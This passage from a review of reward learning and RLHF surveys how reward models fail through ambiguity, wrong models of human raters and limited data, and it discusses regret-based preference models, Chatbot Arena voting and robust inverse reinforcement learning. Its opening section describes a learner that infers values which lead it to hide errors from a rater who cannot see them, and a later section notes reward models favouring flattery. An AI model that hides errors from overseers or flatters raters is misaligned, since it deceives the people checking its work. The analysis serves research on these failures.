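Knowing the rater's beliefs led to the best action in three cases out of four. It failed in the first case because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system is set to hide errors. The comparisons therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, as with the early and late buses. If the rater considers them equally likely and their average value is 6, each may be worth 6, or a success with errors shown may be worth 2 and one with errors hidden 10. A learner that infers the second pair of values will hide errors, even though its human model is correct. The second case has the same ambiguity, and the paper attributes its success to luck.

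In the last two cases, the ambiguity disappears because the value of a course of events is assumed to be the sum of the rewards for its states. Any change to the values that left the ratings the same would break this assumption, so the assumption removes an ambiguity that the ratings alone can't.

Specifying a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs about a smaller number of features. Suppose a rater cares about whether an answer is correct and whether it is well written, but can't check hard answers and assumes that well-written ones are correct. If the rater gives a hard, well-written answer a 5, the learner knows only that the two features are worth 5 together, and good writing could account for all of it. If the rater also scores easy answers that they can check, the score for a correct but badly written answer reveals the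 value of correctness alone. The learner can then apply that value to hard answers, including those the rater would misjudge.

Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if adding and subtracting multiples of the rater's beliefs about the records they see can produce every combination of features that can really occur. It also works if the learner knows enough about the rater's values in advance, for example that good writing is worth nothing in itself. However, the learner has to know what the rater believes and whether each hard answer is correct.

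Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by showing that a substitute model of the rater is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large language model. Their paper is theoretical, so it provides no evidence that such a model would be accurate enough.

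The learner, rather than the rater, may have the partial view, as in the setting Zolnouri and Cayci study. A reward model that scores only the current message can't distinguish two conversations in which the user typed the same words but meant different things, so it is misspecified however the rater behaves. Tracking the earlier conversation can help, though the belief errors in Zolnouri and Cayci's bound limit how much.

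### Whether raters judge results or decisions

Raters who compare short clips of behaviour may also judge something other than the reward collected in each clip. Several proposals fit one formula, in which the log-odds of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 are

$$\sum_{\text{clip 1}} g(s,a) - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} g(s,a).$$

The standard assumption is that $g$ is the reward for each step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Then $g$ is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest.

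Suppose an agent trying to reach a goal gets a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But each wrong step wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's choices better than the standard model in a grid-based task and led to better policies.

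The choice between these human models also affects how ambiguous the reward is. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose based on regret, unlimited choices always determine a reward with the correct optimal policies. If people choose based on total reward, even unlimited choices may not determine such a reward when people make no random errors, when courses of action can differ in length, or when each clip is a single step.

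*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The learner then mistakes the optimal advantage for the reward. For the commuter who wants to be at the office, it learns a reward of −0.9 for staying at home, −1.9 for travelling home and 0 for the other two actions. This learned reward is a potential-shaped version of the office reward, so the best policies are still right.

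The false human model does no harm here because it affects the learned reward only within the ambiguity that doesn't change which behavior is best in this environment. It does harm once a machine can change the environment. In the earlier example, an office that stays open was worth 10 to the commuter, and one that closes after each step was worth about 5.3. Under the learned reward both are worth 0, so the machine has no reason to keep the office open.

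Learners only approximate the advantage, which causes another problem. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant such as 0.1 to the score of every step changes no comparison. But in a task that ends when a robot reaches its goal, the added constant could let the robot earn more reward by going round in circles than by finishing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a later study that tried to make people's choices fit the assumed model, found that extra comparisons that help determine this constant led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

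The regret model also changes the interpretation of how developers train chatbots. Knox and colleagues point out that developers often treat each reply as if nothing came after it (a discount factor of zero). This is a strange assumption for a conversation, but if raters judge by regret, they already take later consequences into account, so always giving the highest-scoring reply is the right policy for the chatbot.

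But regret assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people instead consider what the system they are rating would do. For example, the fast road along a cliff is best for a car that never slips, but a rater who expects the car to slip will prefer a slower road.

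To test this, they showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Participants who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. Each group had 46 people after quality checks, and the analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The study is reasonable evidence that raters' expectations can affect their choices, but weak evidence about how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

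Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical behaviour from the current system before asking for comparisons. This changes raters' beliefs to suit the learner, so the learner doesn't have to model them. Their simulations modestly support the recommendation. When the system moved at random half the time, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for one who expected perfect behaviour. When it moved at random 10% of the time, labels from the rater who expected perfect behaviour led to the higher return, 3.11 against 1.47.

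### Differences between raters that the learner can't see

Most reward models combine comparisons from many people as though one person had made them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* cites a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues on what happens when the learner lacks relevant information, such as the rater's identity.

The missing information can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 70% of raters think A is better than B by 1, and the other 30% think B is better by 4. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 52% of the votes, and the learner infers that A is better by 0.07. But averaged over all raters, B is better by 0.5. The minority's strong preference has little effect because no rater can vote for B more than 100% of the time.

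If each vote were labelled with its rater, the learner could estimate a difference for each group. It would no longer need the false assumption, but the result would be ambiguous. Raters who choose B 98% of the time may care four times as much as the others, or they may care equally and be four times as consistent. The votes fit both accounts, and in the second, A is better by 0.4 on average. In the experiment with tilted bars, where everyone faced the same differences, Xing found that the most consistent person was six times as sensitive to them as the least consistent, so a fourfold gap could come from consistency alone.

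### How far real votes depart from the model

Some misspecification is visible in the votes themselves, because no set of scores can reproduce them. Xing measured it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. The test concerns the voters, so it matters less that the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, date from around 2023 and are long out of date. After removing ties and pairs with few votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models.

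Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the Arena log-odds (measured by their squares) unexplained. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, sampling noise would leave about 2.5% unexplained, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. In the three-answer example where B overtook A, the figure would be about 31%, so Arena voters depart from the model far less than the raters in that example.

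In a rough comparison using these votes, neither sampling error nor error from the human model clearly dominates the fit, even though the data set is well studied. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed frequencies. Xing estimates that about 0.0013 of this comes from the human model, which leaves about 0.0021 for sampling noise. Only the sampling noise shrinks with more data, so the two would be equal at about 23,000 votes on the same pairs.

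The comparison's result weakens if ties count as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$). The inconsistency may also come from combining different prompts and voters rather than from uneven attention. More importantly, the test can't detect a bias that acts like added value for an answer, such as a preference for a confident tone, because the fitted scores absorb it.

Reward models tend to favour long and flattering answers. The preference for length, for example, can have two causes. If raters favour length, the human model is wrong because it treats their bias as part of the answer's value. If raters care only about quality but the longer answer in each pair is also the better one, their votes are consistent with a preference for either length or quality. Having raters compare long, bad answers with short, good ones would solve the second problem but not the first.

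Yang and colleagues try to remove such shortcuts by splitting the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, only the first of which determines the score. A second model learns to predict people's choices from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. In tests on mathematics and dialogue, they report that the resulting reward models are more accurate and respond less to length and flattery. But the training objective counts whatever predicts people's choices as relevant, so it doesn't treat rewarding flattery as a mistake if raters really prefer it.

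## How to tell the errors apart, and which to work on first

Before choosing a remedy, a developer has to know why a reward model gives long answers higher scores. Researchers often use the same words for different problems, which makes the cause harder to find.

### Why people confuse the three errors

All three errors can leave a learner with a wrong reward that fits the data. Rawat and Rust show this for ambiguity with the habit reward, which fits the observed behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward. For false human models, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports that the maximum causal entropy model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. If nothing restricts the reward, the model will therefore fit such behaviour even if people don't decide the way it assumes. With limited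 data, if someone chooses A over B in four of ten choices, a reward that favours B can fit the sample exactly, but a person who picks A 55% of the time would choose it four times or fewer in about a quarter of such samples.

Researchers also mean different things by unlimited data. In Skalse and Abate's theorems, it means the exact probability of every action in one environment. Christiano's lookup table includes much more, because it covers what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The bus passenger, for example, may value every ride at 5, or early buses at 1,000 and late ones at −990, and watching her at one stop forever would not tell us which. Christiano's table also records what she would do when a sign says the next bus is late, and from that we could tell which values she holds if we knew how she makes decisions. The ambiguity theorems therefore don't show that his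 learner would face the same ambiguity.

Data from two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant, but Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showing that such conditions are not enough when data are finite. Suppose we can estimate the average value of a ride at each of two bus stops with a standard error of 0.05. If 50% of buses come early at one stop and 51% at the other, our estimate of how much more the passenger values an early bus has a standard error of about 7. If the figures are 10% and 90%, the standard error is about 0.09. The first pair of stops removes the ambiguity in theory, but we would need far more data to get a precise estimate from it.

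"Unidentifiable" also has two meanings. Skalse and Abate hold the human model fixed, including the discount factor and the dynamics, and ask which rewards fit the behaviour. Rawat and Rust's "identification problem" is whether behaviour determines the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs together. An engineer who confuses the two may choose the wrong remedy. For example, observing the commuter at a second office can distinguish between rewards when the human model is known, but it misled the learner when the commuter was acting out of habit.

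Researchers often assume one error away to study another. Skalse and Abate mostly analyse the case of unlimited data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves its error bounds under the maximum causal entropy model, and Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best. These are sensible simplifications, but a study that excludes an error can't show that the error is small. Sometimes the assumption is easy to miss. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods, which never estimate the dynamics, still assume that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

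### Tests an engineer can run

An engineer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Test | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more of the same data, or refit on random halves | The estimate hardly moves, so sampling error is small; the other errors may remain | The estimate moves enough to change a decision, so there is too little data |
| Fit artificial choices that follow the assumed human model | The learner recovers the reward that produced them | The learner misses it even with plenty of choices, so the reward is ambiguous |
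| Compare equally good rewards after removing harmless differences | They rank policies alike where the machine will work, so the ambiguity between them is harmless there | They disagree there, so ambiguity matters |
| Change the human model within plausible limits | The conclusion stays the same, so errors within those limits do no harm | The conclusion changes, so the engineer needs outside evidence about how people decide |
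| Use a task whose reward is known | The learner recovers the reward, so the model works for this task | The learner misses it by more than sampling error, so the human model is probably wrong |

Refitting is the easiest check because it needs no new data. If an engineer splits 10,000 choices in the ticked-box example into random halves and fits each half separately, the two estimates should typically differ by about 0.04. A much larger gap suggests a mistake in the procedure, and a gap of the expected size shows that more data would change the estimate little. Any new data must have the same mix of questions as the old, because a different mix can shift the estimate by itself if the human model is wrong. Under a correct model, the mix affects only the precision of the estimate, so a shift after the engineer deliberately changes the mix is evidence of misspecification.

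The test with artificial choices works because the learner's human model is correct by design, so only ambiguity and sampling error can make the learner fail. The driving task in *Human irrationality* was a test of this kind. The learner learned almost nothing from the simulated driver who looked furthest ahead, and a better human model could not have helped, because the learner already knew exactly how each driver planned.

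Comparing rewards requires a measure such as STARC distance. The STARC distance between the commuter's office reward and trip reward is zero in the environment where the learner watched the commuter, even though the two rewards differ by as much as 10 for a single action. Someone who compared only the raw numbers would conclude that one of the learners had failed. The engineer should also repeat the STARC comparison in the environment where the machine will work.

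We can test the human model in the ticked-box example by asking how strong the pull must be to reverse the conclusion. The learner that ignores the tick infers that B is better by 0.5, so any pull above 0.5 towards B reverses the ranking. If we know only that the pull is between 0 and 2, A could be anywhere from 0.5 worse to 1.5 better than B, and we should not rank them. If other evidence puts the pull between 1 and 2, A is better across that whole range.

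Testing the learner on choices with known rewards gives the most direct evidence of a wrong human model. Suppose we pay the person so that A is worth exactly 1 more than B. After 1,000 choices, the learner that ignores the tick infers a difference of −0.5, which is 23 standard errors from the truth. Sampling error can't explain that gap, and neither can ambiguity, because under the learner's own model these choices determine the difference in value. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the model is right, since the person may act differently when no money is at stake.

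### Why held-out prediction cannot settle it

The usual test in machine learning is to fit a model on part of the data and predict the rest. This shows when a model has fitted chance patterns because it had too little data. It can't detect ambiguity, because rewards that imply the same behaviour predict the held-out choices equally well. It often can't detect a wrong human model either, because the fitted reward compensates for the error and still predicts both parts of the data well.

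Predicting behaviour after something has changed is a harder test. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged ant. A controller trained to imitate demonstrations failed completely when the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs. A reward learned with a method that separates the reward from the effects of the dynamics let the ant develop a new crawling gait. Testing on held-out demonstrations from the original ant would not have revealed this difference.

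Economists can sometimes run such a test on people. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues (2026), in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. This is much better evidence than a good fit within one group, but it supports the model mainly for changes similar to the one in the experiment. It also may not show what the person values. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he does under a wide range of interventions, but it could still be wrong about his values.

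### Modelling how people err

Christiano recommends work on mistakes because a machine meant to outdo people has to identify which parts of their behaviour to discard. He also favours work on goal inference more generally, because trying to infer goals in every domain where AI can act effectively would show researchers fairly clearly whether their ability to control AI is falling behind their ability to build it. He considers it reasonable to deal with the problem of mistakes when it comes up, but thinks theoretical work can usefully start earlier.

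Chan and colleagues conclude from their simulations that researchers should probably stop assuming that people are rational. This advice is fairly practical, since a rough model of a person's bias often worked better than assuming rationality. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still required a precise model of the bias.

It is hard to know when a model of people's mistakes is right. Better predictions don't show that it is, and an engineer who chooses a model because its inferred goals look sensible is relying on prior beliefs about what people want. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited ability to plan, or on telling whether a bad choice came from false beliefs or from failing to work out the best action. A machine that helps someone has to distinguish these causes, because better information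 only helps with false beliefs.

### How much error is tolerable

Skalse and Abate first ask how much misspecification engineers must remove before the inferred reward becomes reliable, since they can't remove all of it. Without a target, a team can't tell whether its human model is good enough or which flaw to fix next. For example, if a person's values for two options always differ by at least 0.5, an influence smaller than 0.5 that the model ignores can't reverse their ranking, so the team can work on larger influences.

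Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorems, however, put the tolerance for errors in the discount factor or the dynamics at zero, which gives engineers no target to aim for. A useful tolerance requires limits on the possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate describe their results on such limits as preliminary. For these errors, their recommendation therefore depends on theory that researchers have yet to develop.

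They also call for algorithms that keep working when an assumption is wrong, and give as an example *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which addresses errors about the dynamics. Such an error occurs, for instance, when a car learns from demonstrations in another car that handles differently, but treats them as if they came from its own.

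In the paper's main example, an expert tries to reach a good place, worth 1 at every later step, but the expert's machine slips 10% of the time and ends up permanently in a bad place, worth −1. The learner's machine never slips, and a standard learner assumes that the expert's didn't either. It therefore concludes that the expert went to the bad place on purpose, and does the same 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 7.2 on average instead of the 9 it would get by always going to the good place.

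The robust learner trains against an imaginary opponent that takes over a fixed share of its moves and always picks the worst move available. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the learner and the opponent together visit each place as often as the expert did. If the opponent controls 10% of moves, those moves account for all of the expert's slips. The learner can then match the expert's visits while always aiming for the good place, and it earns the full 9.

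Viano and colleagues tested the robust method on five kinds of grid, with up to 20% noise in the expert's environment and up to 10% in the learner's. The standard method got worse as the two environments diverged, while the robust one performed nearly as well as a learner that knew the true reward. The robust method did slightly worse than the standard one in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise, because it was designed to handle errors that weren't present.

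The main weakness is that someone has to choose the opponent's strength. The headline comparisons use the best-performing of four settings, which an engineer can't identify without knowing the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing the strength, based on a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. The opponent also represents only one kind of mistake, so it would not help with the ticked box, where the person knows exactly what each choice leads to.

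Viano and colleagues also prove that a standard learner's loss is at most proportional to the mismatch in dynamics. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result, because it concerns how well the learner performs when it reproduces the expert's pattern of visits and the reward depends only on the state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The bound is also loose, since in the example it allows a loss of 18, the whole gap between the best and worst policies, while the actual loss is 1.8.

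### Asking only what the data can answer

Econometricians often want to predict the effect of a particular change, which may not require knowing the true reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza‐Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that behaviour can determine such an effect even when it doesn't determine the model.

Suppose the city introduces a fare that costs the commuter 5 for each trip to the office. Under the office reward, the fare reduces how often a Boltzmann-rational commuter sets out from 71% of the time to 60%. The trip reward gives the same prediction, because the fare changes both rewards by the same amount and the difference between them is still potential shaping. An analyst can therefore predict the effect of the fare without knowing whether the commuter likes the office or the journey. However, the two rewards give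 different predictions for the effect of closing the office after each step.

When the data allow several answers, an analyst can report the whole range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows how to compute this range, for example for a policy's average effect on welfare. For the closing office, the range for how often the commuter sets out would span at least 62% to 99%. Reporting the range is more honest than reporting a single figure that depends on an arbitrary convention, but the range may be too wide to guide a decision.

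*Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) also starts from the question the analyst wants to answer. Analysts usually fix some quantities using outside information and estimate the rest from behaviour. The paper looks for the division that makes the answer least sensitive to small errors in the fixed quantities. This adds some protection against misspecification to an approach that otherwise deals with ambiguity, but only against small errors.

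This is the most useful of the recommendations for someone with a specific question, because it can show that an ambiguous reward doesn't matter. But even when the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer, the answer may still depend on a false human model. If the commuter travels out of habit and doesn't react to prices, both rewards give the same wrong prediction about the fare's effect. The answers to many other important questions do depend on which reward is correct. Kalouptsidi and colleagues study firms entering and leaving a market and farmers choosing how to use land, and in each case they find some questions that the ambiguity affects and some that it doesn't. A machine that acts for someone across many situations can't limit itself in advance to those where the ambiguity doesn't matter.

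### Avoiding the inference

An engineer can avoid inferring rewards by having the machine copy people. Imitation needs no theory of human mistakes and no convention for choosing between rewards. But it can't be expected to do better than the people it copies, and it is fragile when conditions change, as the ant example showed. It can also fall short in difficult traffic. Rawat and Rust cite a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues in which adding reinforcement learning to imitation led to 38% fewer safety failures in challenging driving scenarios than imitation alone.

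Another approach is to use the inferred reward but optimise it conservatively, on the assumption that it may be wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest this, and cite work by Krakovna, Turner, Griffin and their colleagues. Caution can limit the damage from any of the three errors, so the engineer doesn't have to find out which one is present. Suppose A is worth 1 or 11, the choices fit both values equally well, and getting A means giving up 5. A machine that maximises the average goes ahead because the average gain is 1, while one that protects against the worst case declines because it could lose 4.

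But that machine misses a gain of 6 if A is really worth 11, and if arbitrarily low values also fit, it will never act. Someone still has to decide which values are plausible. Choosing between candidate rewards also doesn't protect the machine if they all share a false assumption. It can then be confidently wrong, like the learner that watched Alice procrastinate. A general penalty on large or irreversible effects doesn't depend on the learner's confidence, but it also discourages large changes that the person wants.

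Engineers can also change the conditions in which people make judgements so that their behaviour is closer to the assumed model. Xing proposes helping raters notice more, and Dandekar and colleagues propose showing them the system's typical behaviour first. A rater who spots a hidden flaw gives better information whatever model the learner uses, so the learner needs fewer votes. Improving raters' conditions is therefore one of the few measures that may help with more than one error.

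Chan and colleagues think it is probably easier to learn how people err than to make them act rationally. They even suggest training demonstrators to act short-sightedly, since short-sighted drivers revealed more about their preferences in the simulations. They didn't test this with real people, and it would work only if the learner knew precisely how short-sighted the trained demonstrators had become. Helping raters see more is less risky, but it can only address oversights that the designer already suspects.
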